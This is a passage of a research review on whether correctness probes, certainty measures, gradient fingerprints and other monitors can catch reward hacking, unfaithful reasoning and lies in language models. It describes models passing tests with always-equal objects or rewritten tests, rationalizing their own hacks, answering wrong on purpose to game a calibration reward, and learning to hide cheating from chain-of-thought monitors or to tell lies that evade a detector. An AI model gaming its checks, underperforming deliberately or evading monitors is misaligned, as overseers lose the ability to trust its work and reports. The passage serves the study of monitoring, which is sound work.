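A monitor that depends on the model's opinion misses wrong answers that the model believes. Based on Lu's counts for the selected math problems, a monitor that read self-judgement perfectly and flagged every answer the model rejected would catch only 25% of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers, because the model endorsed the other 75%. It would also flag 7% of the right ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, the same monitor would catch 77% of the wrong answers but also flag 59% of the right ones. Because of how the problems were selected, these figures don't represent normal use.

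Adjusting the threshold helps little. At one setting, Cheang and colleagues' detector caught 87% of unassociated errors while wrongly flagging about 8% of right answers. For associated errors, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of right answers. Raising that catch rate to 70% pushed false alarms to 42%, because these errors and the right answers have such similar hidden states.

Better training data could improve a probe only if the model's hidden states differ between right and wrong answers, as they may on TruthfulQA. If the model learned a false fact and nothing that contradicts it, the answer and the signal are wrong for the same reason. Cheang and colleagues recommend adding outside checks, such as looking up the fact in a document, which can expose the mistake even when the hidden states show no sign of doubt.

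## Can a signal about correctness reveal reward hacking or unfaithful reasoning?

A monitor that reads correctness from a model's hidden states can expose a reward hack only if those states represent the hack as a wrong answer. If the hack passes the tests, the states might instead represent it as a success, or represent both that the tests will accept the program and that it doesn't do the task. Unfaithful reasoning is even harder to detect this way, because a model can give a correct answer along with reasoning that played no part in producing it.

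### One coding task, five programs

Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that sorts a list, and rewards the model if the function passes two tests, one of which checks that [3, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2, 3]. The model could write a real sorting function, or it could write one that returns an object that counts as equal to anything, so that every comparison in the tests succeeds. The table shows what two ideal probes would output, one for objective correctness and one for self-judgement.

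| What the program does | Does the task? | Passes the tests? | Correctness probe | Self-judgement probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts the list | Yes | Yes | Right | Right |
| Returns the always-equal object, which the model regards as a solution | No | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| Returns the always-equal object, which the model regards as a cheat | No | Yes | Wrong | Wrong |
| Sorts the list, but also rewrites the tests so that they can't fail | Yes | Yes | Right | Right |
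| Always returns [1, 2, 3], and so fails the second test | No | No | Wrong | Either |

The developer wants an alarm for every program except the first. A perfect correctness probe would miss the program that sorts the list and rewrites the tests. A self-judgement probe would also miss the always-equal object whenever the model classifies it as a solution. Lu's results suggest that probes trained on correctness labels often behave like self-judgement probes.

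Some correct programs also cheat. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) has a separate category for solutions that pass the true evaluation but also overwrite the function that runs the tests. *EvilGenie* (2025), a reward hacking benchmark, includes a case that its creators classified as hacking even though the solution was fully correct. Even a highly accurate signal about correctness can't flag such cases.

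A reading of "wrong" doesn't imply hacking either, since honest programs have bugs. The developer could limit the alarm to programs that pass the tests but still read as wrong. Suppose 1,000 programs pass, 100 of them are hacks, and the model regards 60 of the hacks as cheats. If the probe flags 80% of those 60, none of the other hacks and 5% of the 900 honest programs, it raises 93 alarms. About half are false, and 52 hacks get through. (All these numbers are invented.)

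### Test results as labels

The correctness probe in the table needs labels from a standard other than the tests. In coding, test results are the most convenient labels, but they assign y = 1 to every successful hack, so the probe learns to classify such hacks as correct.

Collecting more data from training doesn't solve this. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker, such as a test suite, determines the reward. It considers a monitor with access to every prompt, response and checker result, plus the model's weights, probabilities and gradients. If the checker's results are the only information about correctness in this data, the monitor can't identify which accepted responses are hacks, because the data would look the same whether a particular accepted response was a hack or a solution. The developer therefore has to add outside information,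 such as hidden tests, human labels or examples of known hacks.

### What models represent about their own hacks

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied how a model's assessment of its hacks changes during training. They trained models on programming problems with an incomplete test suite that had three loopholes, including the always-equal object, and reserved a complete suite for evaluation. The score on the incomplete suite rose to 0.86, while the score on the complete suite peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12 as hacks replaced real solutions.

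One illustration follows a sorting task through training. At step 20, the model sorts the list. At step 40, it returns an object that always compares as equal and treats this as a valid way to match the target. At step 80, it writes, "I'm not sure this truly counts, but I'll go with it." By step 140, it acknowledges that the object doesn't sort anything and submits it because the tests will accept it. A self-judgement monitor would miss the hack at step 40 and catch it at step 140, although the program is essentially the same.

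Beigi and colleagues also measured three abilities separately. Before hacking became common, models got better first at judging whether a program was correct, then at predicting whether the tests would accept it, and then at reasoning about loopholes. Suppressing the hidden-state directions for these abilities reduced hacking and left ordinary coding accuracy mostly intact. A model can therefore represent correctness separately from acceptance by the tests, so a correctness probe might catch hacks. But the researchers read the hidden states while the model was answering questions about a finished program, and the same information may not be available while the model is writing one.

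A model's verdict on a reward hack can also depend on whether the hack is its own. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly identified always-equal objects and similar tricks as reward hacks when asked factual questions about them, both before and after training. When asked about its own use of these tricks, it tended to rationalize them, and training made this worse. A probe trained to detect the model's verdict on factual questions might therefore misread the model's verdict on its own code.

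Agents do sometimes clearly admit to a hack in their reasoning. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* gives an example in which a coding agent wrote that a genuine solution would be "Hard", and that it could "fudge" one by making a verification function always return true. A correctness probe might well have caught this hack, but OpenAI's text monitor already did.

### Probes trained on hacking itself

Several research groups have trained probes to detect reward hacking directly. Their results show whether hidden states contain information about hacking, but not whether a correctness signal would reveal it.

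In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned Falcon, Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters using adapters, which are small sets of added weights. For each model, they trained a control adapter on ordinary instructions and a hack adapter on examples of reward hacking. They used sparse autoencoders to convert the hidden states of the last four layers into features, then trained linear classifiers to identify which adapter had produced those features. The monitor scores an answer by averaging the classifiers' probabilities over all tokens and layers, and it raises an alarm if the score is 0.5 or above.

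The researchers then tested the monitor on new adapters, trained on mixtures in which 5% to 90% of the examples showed hacking. They used GPT-4o's judgement of each answer as the standard and reported F1, a score that combines the catch rate with the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × correct alarms / (actual hacks + all alarms).

A monitor that raises 64 alarms and catches 15 of 20 hacks has an F1 of 30/84, or 0.36. Across all the adapters with hacking data, including the original hack adapter, F1 ranged from 0.760 for the Llama model with 5% hacking data to 0.961 for the Llama model trained only on hacking.

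These scores are hard to interpret because the labels show which adapter produced each answer, not whether the answer was a hack. An honest answer from the hack adapter still counted as hacking during training. The classifier may therefore partly detect traces of the fine-tuning, such as a change in style. The monitor's average output rose with the share of hacking data, but this could happen whether it detects hacking or those traces. F1 can also be high for a useless monitor when hacks are common. If 80% of answers are hacks, a monitor that flags everything has an F1 of 0.89. A better test would compare hacked and honest answers from the same adapter.

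Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) made that kind of comparison in *HACKTRACE*. They collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by a single model, Qwen3-8B, and labelled the behaviour in each one. Their prompts encouraged shortcuts because the model took them in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts under a neutral prompt. They computed AUROC separately for each problem, so a detector couldn't score well just by recognizing which problems are easy to cheat on.

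Detector performance depended heavily on how shortcuts were labelled. One set of labels marked every attempted shortcut, while the other marked only shortcuts that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. When the model could edit the tests, hidden-state detectors trained on attempts ranked attempts above other behaviour with AUROCs of 0.962 to 0.998. Detectors trained on successful exploits scored 0.133 to 0.650 on the same task, so most of them ranked attempted cheating below honest work. Only 333 of the 2,478 shortcuts in that part of the test set had succeeded, and success-based labels grouped the failed ones with honest programs. The gap was much smaller when the model couldn't edit the tests.

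Detectors trained on labels that combined hacking with its outcome often failed to recognize hacking itself. This didn't directly test a correctness probe, but it suggests that inferring hacking from a signal about outcomes may be unreliable. Jiang and colleagues also found 150 attempts that passed the hidden tests despite containing a shortcut. Nearly all of these programs solved the problem properly but added special cases for the visible inputs.

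Hidden states added only a little to what the finished code revealed. A detector that used 22 simple features of the code and tests scored 0.985 across all problems. The best detector that used only the hidden states computed while the model was writing scored 0.987, and combining the two gave 0.997. Detectors that ran the model again afterwards to read new hidden states scored 0.990 to 0.998, but they took about four times as long as the combined detector. The hidden states computed during writing are available before the program is finished, but they are less reliable on unfamiliar hacks. Detectors that had seen no examples of test tampering scored 0.76 to 0.82 on it, and the detector that had scored 0.987 fell to 0.634 in another coding environment.

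### Preparing a monitor before hacking appears

A probe can be trained on a model's own hacks only after the model has started to hack. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to train one before then. They had another language model write examples of reasoning that used an exploit, considered an exploit but rejected it, or never considered one. They then ran this text through GPT-OSS-20B, which hardly ever hacked at that stage, and trained a small network on the resulting hidden states.

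They then froze the monitor and applied it to a version of the model that had learned to hack during 360 steps of reinforcement learning. On 553 of that model's responses, the monitor separated hacking tokens from others with an AUROC of 0.995. It flagged every hacked response and raised 14 false alarms. Ten of these were on responses where a language-model judge had also marked hacking-related passages. In one of those ten, the model had committed to an exploit but stopped before submitting any code.

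The token score excludes some of the hardest passages, such as those that only consider an exploit, because the researchers didn't label them. The monitor was also trained on written depictions of hacking, so it may depend on the model reasoning openly about exploits. The result is good evidence that a monitor can still work after one round of training, at least when the kind of hack is known in advance. It is not evidence about correctness signals, which would have to detect hacks without training examples of them.

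### When the text no longer reveals the hack

A hidden-state monitor is most useful if it catches hacks that a reader of the text would miss. The LessWrong post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a hack that was visible in the text. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained on arithmetic with a deliberately flawed checker, learned to copy a wrong number from the prompt that the checker would accept. A probe detected this with an AUROC of 0.998, but a simple program that compared the answer with the number in the prompt was right every time. Before the model started writing, the probe's AUROC was only 0.565.

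The author then changed the checker to require written steps, hoping that the model would invent some to disguise the copying. Instead, the model learned to do the arithmetic. The experiment used only one small model and single training runs, but it illustrates why evidence about disguised hacks is scarce. Training can reinforce such a hack only if the model occasionally produces it.

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports on open models trained with a reward that depended on both the task and a monitor of their written reasoning. The training used two coding environments, one with an honest way to earn the reward and one where only hacking worked. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while they continued to hack. According to the abstract, linear probes on the hidden states during the reasoning still had high recall, meaning they caught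 most hacks.

High recall alone doesn't show that a monitor works, because a probe that flags everything has perfect recall. Still, the result supports the central argument for monitoring hidden states, since they contained information about the hack even after the text monitor could no longer detect it. The paper also reports that hacking made the hidden states during reasoning diverge from those during the answer. A correctness probe that reads only the answer might therefore miss information that a probe on the reasoning would find.

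A probe can read hidden states and still depend mostly on what the text says. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Removing the words that gave the behaviour away lowered the AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. On models trained to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it, the sandbagging probe scored 0.51, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered test, and the bias probe scored 0.58, compared with 0.74.

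Even when a probe outperforms a text monitor, the text may still contain the information the probe detects. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues introduced nine tasks on analysing chains of thought, such as predicting what a model will do next. Probes often did better than prompted language models on these tasks, but so did a method that only counts words. A fair comparison therefore needs a text monitor trained on the same examples as the probe.

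### Detecting an error without predicting its effect

A signal can detect that something is wrong without predicting whether the answer will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) created arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. For instance, the conversation might give the price of three $12 shirts as $37 and then ask for the price after a $10 discount. A model that accepts $37 will answer $27, while one that recomputes the first step will get the correct answer, $26.

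The researchers tested Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, including one with its long reasoning mode both on and off. Probes separated corrupted conversations from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 for every model. On kinds of error they hadn't seen in training, the probes scored above 0.91. But they did only about as well as chance at predicting which errors would turn a correct final answer into a wrong one, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53.

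The probe raised an alarm on 96% to 100% of the corrupted conversations, so it hardly distinguished errors that mattered from errors that didn't. Having the model redo the corrupted step lowered the alarm rate to between 32% and 39% but did not make the final answers more accurate. The state the probe detected therefore probably did not cause the wrong answers.

The scores near 0.5 are less precise than they look because few answers changed from right to wrong. The models with ordinary settings solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, and corruption lowered their accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points. The researchers trained the probes to detect corruption, and probes trained on final answers might have predicted failure better. Goel and colleagues claim only that the information is present in the hidden states, not that the model uses it.

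A monitor for reward hacking likewise has to detect that the model is using a leaked answer in the prompt or a loophole in the tests. A probe might detect only that the leak or loophole exists, but an honest model can represent that too.

### Measuring how early the reward is secured

One way to detect whether a model uses a loophole is to measure how much of its reasoning it needs to earn the reward. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduced TRACE, a method based on the assumption that exploiting a loophole takes less effort than solving the problem. TRACE cuts off a chain of thought at several points, makes the model answer immediately and records the average reward at each point. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of the chain used.

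Suppose TRACE cuts a hacking model's chain of thought and an honest model's at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their length. The hacking model earns average rewards of 0.9, 1, 1, 1 and 1 at these points, while the honest model earns 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. Each model's score is the area under the straight lines joining its points, which is about 0.99 for the hacking model and 0.35 for the honest one. The alarm threshold is the model's average score before reinforcement learning, on the assumption that it wasn't hacking yet.

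TRACE needs only the flawed reward, not the true answer, a probe or the model's confidence. Wang, Joshi and colleagues tested it with loopholes they had planted in mathematics and coding tasks. One loophole was the correct answer, disguised as a problem number in the prompt. To label the responses, they replaced the disguised answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model still solved the problem.

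With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, TRACE reached an F1 near 1.0 on mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter text monitor scored below 0.1. TRACE also detected models that exploited a checker accepting any negative number. Their written reasoning looked normal until they added a minus sign to the final answer, but their early answers were already negative.

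Text monitors did better when the loophole took more work to use. When the hint was a calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of the number 12, the model had to write down some of the calculation, which the larger text monitor could detect. TRACE and text monitors therefore miss partly different cases.

TRACE's main weakness is that an honest model can also know the answer early. Boppana and colleagues found that large reasoning models often settle on an answer to a recall question near the start of the chain of thought, which would look like hacking under TRACE. Wang, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits problems that require extended reasoning, and that multiple-choice questions are difficult for it because models can guess. A model that already hacks before training would also raise the threshold, making later hacks harder to detect.

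### Gradient fingerprints

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, look at how the model's weights would have to change to make a response more likely. The list of those changes is a gradient. Their method, Grift, first measures how improbable the model finds its own response y to the prompt x:

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, earlier tokens of y).

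Grift adds small adapters to the five layers where hidden states change most from the previous layer, and computes the gradient of L with respect to the adapter weights only. It then compresses the gradient with a fixed random projection and scales it to length 1 to get the response's fingerprint.

A clustering algorithm divides the fingerprints into two groups without any labels. To find out which group contains the hacks, someone inspects the 16 responses nearest to the centre of each group. In the experiments, strong language models did the inspecting. If d_hack and d_honest are a response's squared distances from the two centres, its hacking score is

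S = e^(−d_hack) / (e^(−d_hack) + e^(−d_honest)).

With distances of 0.2 and 0.9, for example, the score is 0.67.

The researchers compared Grift with TRACE and a text monitor while models were learning to hack. On coding problems, the F1 scores were around 0.8 for Grift, 0.6 for TRACE and 0.1 for the text monitor. On logic questions from law school admission tests, they were around 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The logic questions had no planted loophole, but they were multiple choice, so a model could earn the reward by guessing. GPT-5 judged whether the written reasoning was consistent with the correct solution. This test comes close to the problem of detecting bad reasoning behind right answers, which a correctness probe isn't designed to do.

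On mathematics, Grift also did better at most stages than a linear classifier trained on labelled hidden states from the same layers. Gradients may make the relevant information easier to extract, but computing them requires an extra backward pass through the model.

Grift performed worse on mathematics once more than 90% of the responses were hacks, because its clustering algorithm tends to form groups of similar size. It also depends on whoever inspects the 32 sample responses. The researchers say that hacked reasoning often contains small inconsistencies that an inspector can notice. If training removed those inconsistencies, the groups might remain separate, but nobody could tell from the text which one contained the hacks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* formally describes the same limit, which is that gradients can't identify hacks without some outside information about correctness.

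### Right answers with invented reasoning

Anthropic has traced unfaithful reasoning with attribution graphs, which map how a model's internal features influence one another and its output. When Claude received a hint about the answer to a difficult math problem, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint, writing steps that looked like a derivation but were chosen to reach the hinted answer. For example, if a problem asks for five times some cosine and the hint is 4, a model can write that the cosine is 0.8 without calculating it.

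A correctness probe would not help much here. If the hint is right, the final answer is right too, and the probe should classify it as correct. If the hint is wrong, the probe might flag the answer, but it would do the same for an honest mistake. A probe on the intermediate steps could flag the false cosine if the model represents it as false.

Other probes detect the hint itself. In *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), probes used the hidden states of Qwen and Gemma models at the end of the chain of thought to identify which answer a hint had suggested. They were right more than 86% of the time in every setting, even when the reasoning didn't mention the hint. In one middle layer, accuracy was 99% at the start of the chain, fell towards chance (25%) partway through, and returned to 95% near the end.

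The return near the end suggests that the hint becomes relevant again as the model settles on an answer. But the probes' accuracy was also high when the model's final answer did not follow the hint. Like Goel and colleagues' corruption probes, these probes detect that the information is present, so they would give much the same result for a model that considers a hint and rejects it as for one that follows it.

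The timing of a signal may be more informative than its level. If a probe can read the final answer long before the text gives one, as on the recall questions in Boppana and colleagues' study, the rest of the reasoning probably didn't determine the answer. On these questions, early commitment was strongest in the largest model, the full DeepSeek-R1, where the probe's accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. In versions with 7 to 32 billion parameters, it stayed flat until late in the chain, then rose.

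A mismatch of this kind shows that the text is a poor account of how the model reached its answer, but it doesn't identify the real cause. The model may have remembered a fact, guessed, or copied a hint. Researchers can distinguish copying from the other two by changing the hint and checking whether the answer changes with it, as Wang, Joshi and colleagues did for their labels.

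## What happens when the signal is used in training

Most of the monitors described so far only observed the model. Developers may also want to train on the signal, either to teach a model which answers to favour when no answer key exists or to discourage it from cheating. Critics expect such training to raise the signal without making answers more correct, and several experiments since 2025 have tested this.

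The results depend on how training uses the signal. It can serve as a reward, where a higher reading raises the model's score, or as a penalty, where an alarm lowers it. It can also serve as a review aid that only selects examples for people to check, and their verdicts then determine the score. Few of the experiments used a probe for correctness. Most used a related signal, such as the certainty in a model's output probabilities, its stated confidence, a probe for lies or a monitor of its written reasoning, so their results apply to correctness probes only by analogy.

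### Certainty as the only reward

Intuitor is a training method that rewards a model for being certain and never checks whether its answers are right. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, compute certainty from the probabilities that the model gives to every possible next token. If there are V possible tokens and token j has probability p_j, the certainty at that position is

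−(1/V) · Σ log(V · p_j),

and the certainty of a response is the average over its tokens. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a certainty of 0, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 give 1.61.

For each problem, the model writes several answers, and Intuitor compares their certainties u with one another:

weight = (u − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

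Training makes answers with a positive weight more likely and answers with a negative weight less likely. Three answers with certainties of 1, 2 and 3 have weights of about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If all three certainties rise by 10, the weights stay the same, so training does not reward an equal increase in certainty across all answers.

Intuitor trains a language model by rewarding it for certainty in its own answers. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, without seeing the solutions, improved from 54.4% to 61.2% on new problems of the same kind. The same model reached 63.6% when it was rewarded for correct answers instead. On programming problems, which neither version had trained on, the Intuitor model improved from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the version rewarded for correct answers scored 8.5%. Certainty therefore contains enough information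 about quality to improve a model for a while.

Zhao and colleagues also trained the model to maximize certainty directly. Certainty rose quickly and accuracy improved at first, but then the model collapsed. Training with the relative weights remained stable in the same comparison.

Relative weighting does not guarantee stable training, however. With the original settings, training a 7-billion-parameter model failed almost from the start. It needed a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more sampled answers per problem. The choice of certainty measure also matters. Rewarding low entropy, another measure of certainty, led a 1.5-billion-parameter model to produce the same character over and over, whatever the prompt.

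After Intuitor training, certainty separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones better than it did after ordinary reinforcement learning. That is encouraging for a monitor, but the model was also more certain overall, so an alarm threshold chosen before training might no longer work. The training used mathematics, where certainty and correctness usually go together. On a subject where the model is confidently wrong, the same method would reward its wrong answers.

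### Accurate confidence, worse answers

A developer might try to prevent inflated confidence by rewarding accuracy and calibration together. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can backfire, because a model may get a higher reward by giving a wrong answer on purpose and reporting that it is wrong.

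Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let c be the confidence that the model states, from 0 to 1. One natural reward is

reward = y − 2(c − y)².

If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected reward is

p − 2[p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²].

The expected reward is highest when c = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its expected reward is then p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1).

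For a question with p = 0.8, the model's expected reward is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. For a harder question with p = 0.3, it is 0.3 × (−0.4) = −0.12. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a stated confidence of 0, gets a reward of 0. Whenever p is below 0.5, this is higher than the expected reward for trying to answer correctly. The model's answers therefore get worse, but its confidence stays perfectly calibrated because it is never right when it states 0.

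Replacing the 2 in the formula with 1 removes the incentive to fail on purpose. The expected reward for honest confidence becomes p², which is never negative and always rises as the model gets better. Tan and colleagues prove that, for rewards that already make honest confidence the best choice, the incentive disappears if a right answer stated with zero confidence gets at least as much reward as a wrong one. With the factor of 2, the right answer gets −1 and the wrong one gets 0, while with a factor of 1 both get 0.

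The researchers tested both versions, along with a reward for correct answers alone, on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. BigMath and DeepMath contain mathematics problems. HotpotQA-Modified contains questions about a set of documents, two of which the researchers removed at random, so the model sometimes lacks the information it needs. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly after training.

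| Test questions | Right answers only | Confidence reward, factor 1 | Confidence reward, factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% |
| HotpotQA-Modified, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% |
| HotpotQA-Modified, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9% | 39.8% | 0.0% |

The results on HotpotQA-Modified fit the theory best. With the factor of 2, the model lost more than half its accuracy on hard questions but only about a sixth on easy ones. On DeepMath it gave up altogether, even on questions it had a good chance of answering, and gave responses such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On BigMath it hardly changed, although its average accuracy on the hard problems was well below 50%. So an incentive to fail on purpose doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to do so in training, and Tan and colleagues leave open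 what determines whether it does.

The models in this experiment stated their confidence in words, but a similar reward based on a probe could create the same incentive. An accurate probe would correctly classify a deliberately wrong answer as wrong, so developers who looked only at the probe's calibration would see no problem. They would also need to track the model's accuracy against an outside standard.

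### Probes as rewards

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal features as the reward in training to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. There is often no simple program that can check every claim in an open-ended answer, so they used probes on the model's internal representations to supply the reward. In its own account of the work, the interpretability company Goodfire reports that hallucinations fell without unwanted side effects and that the probes still worked as monitors after training.

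This is important evidence against the view that a probe always stops working once developers train on it. It doesn't show that the probe is still as reliable as before, because the remaining hallucinations may be mostly ones it misses. To rule that out, developers need to check the trained model's statements against sources that weren't used in the reward.

The forum post *mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for rl* describes a case closer to a correctness signal. It compared Qwen3.5-4B's average features on right and wrong solutions to grade-school math problems, and chose ten features associated with success and ten with failure. These features had a correlation of 0.54 with correctness. During training, they supplied a reward for each token, in addition to the usual reward for a right final answer. The model's accuracy on the same kind of problem rose from 64% to 83%. When the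 features were used to score whole solutions instead, accuracy reached only 76%.

The post also reports no loss on MMLU and no clear increase in hacking on prompts designed to reveal it. Part of the improvement presumably came from the reward for right answers, which also limits how much the model can gain by satisfying the features alone. A developer would lose that protection on tasks without an answer key, where an internal reward would be most useful.

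### A lie detector that decides what people review

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment on internal signals in training, which concerns lies. It describes a hypothetical company with two kinds of reviewers who judge a model's responses. Expensive reviewers notice lies and reject them, while cheap reviewers miss them and prefer the more pleasing response, which is often the false one. To save money, the company uses a probe to choose which responses the expensive reviewers see.

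The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive response. In one conversation, an internal log shows that an app recommended unsuitable content to children because of a fault. When the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, the truthful response describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. A lie here means a response that directly contradicts information the model has been given, so the detector does not test correctness in general.

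The detector was a logistic regression on hidden states from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, at the last token of the response. Cundy and Gleave fitted it on 5% of the data, then used it to simulate the reviewers' preferences for the rest. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1. With these values, the simulated reviewers preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time.

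Two methods of training on these preferences gave very different results. In on-policy training, the model writes its own responses and learns from their scores. In off-policy training, it learns from a fixed set of responses written beforehand. The next table shows results for three of the trained models on the same 100 prompts.

| Training method | Detector's catch rate | Share of the trained model's responses that were lies |
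|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 95% | 8% |
| On-policy | 57% | 93% |
| Off-policy | 82% | 15% |

With on-policy training, the deception rate jumped above 85% once the catch rate fell below roughly 70% to 75%. With off-policy training, it rose gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic catch rates.

The point values alone don't explain that jump. If every lie had the same chance t of detection, a lie would be worth 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t points on average. At t = 57%, that is 0.29 points, far less than the 1 point for the truth. Lying would score higher than telling the truth only if t were below a third. But when a model writes its own responses, training can favour the particular lies that the detector tends to miss, and the deceptive models did evade the detector with very high probability. A model that learns from fixed responses has much less opportunity to find such lies.

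A higher catch rate also brings more false alarms. Allowing 1 false alarm per 1,000 truthful responses gave a catch rate of about 68%, which was in the dangerous range. Allowing 10 per 1,000 raised it to about 91%. A company that chose the lower false-alarm rate to save its reviewers' time could therefore end up with a much less honest model.

Another safeguard was a pull towards the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. On-policy training maximizes

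score − β · D,

where D measures how far the trained model's response probabilities have moved from the earlier model's, and β sets the strength of the pull. With a catch rate near 70%, deception fell towards zero as β increased. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of the responses were undetected lies, and their language became increasingly unnatural. Developers often add this term to keep a model's writing fluent, but here it also helped keep the model honest. It worked because the earlier model was fairly honest to begin with. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the strongest models could use as much of it, since developers now train reasoning models with ever smaller values of β.

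The evasive models' lies scored below the detector's alarm threshold, but many still scored well above truthful responses. A lower threshold would have caught many of them, but with more false alarms. Training had lowered the lies' scores just enough to pass, as expected when passing by a wider margin earns no extra reward.

Cundy and Gleave recommend catch rates above 90%, off-policy training, a strong penalty for moving away from a trusted model, and separate monitors that are not used in training. Their evidence comes from one dataset, with simulated reviewers and models of up to 8 billion parameters. The dataset has no measure of response quality, so it reveals little about how honesty trades off against usefulness. Larger models could make detection easier, because detectors tend to improve with model size, but a stronger training process could also find the detector's gaps from fewer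 examples. Deception generally increased when they used a more powerful model to predict the rewards.

### What a frozen copy protects

The model in training wrote a response, and a frozen copy of the original model, whose weights stayed the same throughout, then read it. The lie detector used only the frozen copy's hidden states.

The frozen copy always produces the same hidden states for the same text, and therefore the same score, so developers can compare scores from different stages of training. The trained model can affect the score only through the text it writes, not by changing its own activations.

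The text a model writes can still fool a detector that runs on a frozen copy. The detector passes any lie that the frozen copy processes as truthful, and on-policy training can search for such lies. Zhao and colleagues found a similar weakness in Intuitor. When a frozen copy measured certainty, the model learned within about 100 training steps to add irrelevant material that raised its score. Its responses became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. Training remained stable when the model being trained measured its own certainty, so that the measure changed along with the model.

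A frozen copy also loses the main advantage of hidden states, which is information that the text doesn't reveal. Its only input is the prompt and the other model's response, so it is in effect a text monitor made from an older model. It may not recognize a fact or a trick that the new model learned later.

Reading the live model avoids this loss but exposes the hidden states themselves to training. Training can produce models whose internal monitors miss bad behaviour. Intuitor stayed stable with certainty measured on the live model, but this is only weak reassurance, because the test measured accuracy on mathematics problems and involved no bad behaviour for a monitor to miss.

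A probe's weights can stay frozen while the model it reads changes. Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze their reward-hacking monitor and applied it to the hidden states of the model that had learned to hack, where it still caught every hacked response. The monitor kept access to the new model's private information, but nothing guaranteed that its old weights would still fit. They did fit in this case, but the monitor had played no part in the model's training.

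### Penalties on written reasoning

The best-known evidence on penalties comes from monitoring a model's text. In March 2025, OpenAI reported an experiment in which GPT-4o monitored a reasoning model's chain of thought during training on coding tasks. The model received a lower reward whenever GPT-4o detected an intention to cheat. It solved more tasks honestly and cheated less often than an unpenalized model, but the monitor missed almost all of its remaining cheating.

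A hypothetical example shows why this can be a bad trade. Suppose a model cheats on 40 of 100 tasks and the monitor catches 36. After training with the penalty, the model cheats on only 20, but the monitor catches just one. Cheating has halved, but undetected cases have risen from 4 to 19. A developer who judged the training by the number of alarms would conclude that it had almost eliminated cheating.

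The monitor in this experiment saw the model's reasoning but not its actions, which made concealment easier. OpenAI designed it this way to isolate the effect of penalizing the reasoning. A monitor that also read the code could have caught some of the hidden cheating. The accompanying paper, *CoT Monitoring*, reports that light pressure on the reasoning made agents both more capable and better behaved, but OpenAI warned that developers would find it hard to tell when a model begins to hide its intentions. It recommended not putting strong pressure on the reasoning and, if users needed to see a cleaner version, having a separate model summarize or edit it.

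Developers can also apply such a penalty by mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, the share of reward hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent.

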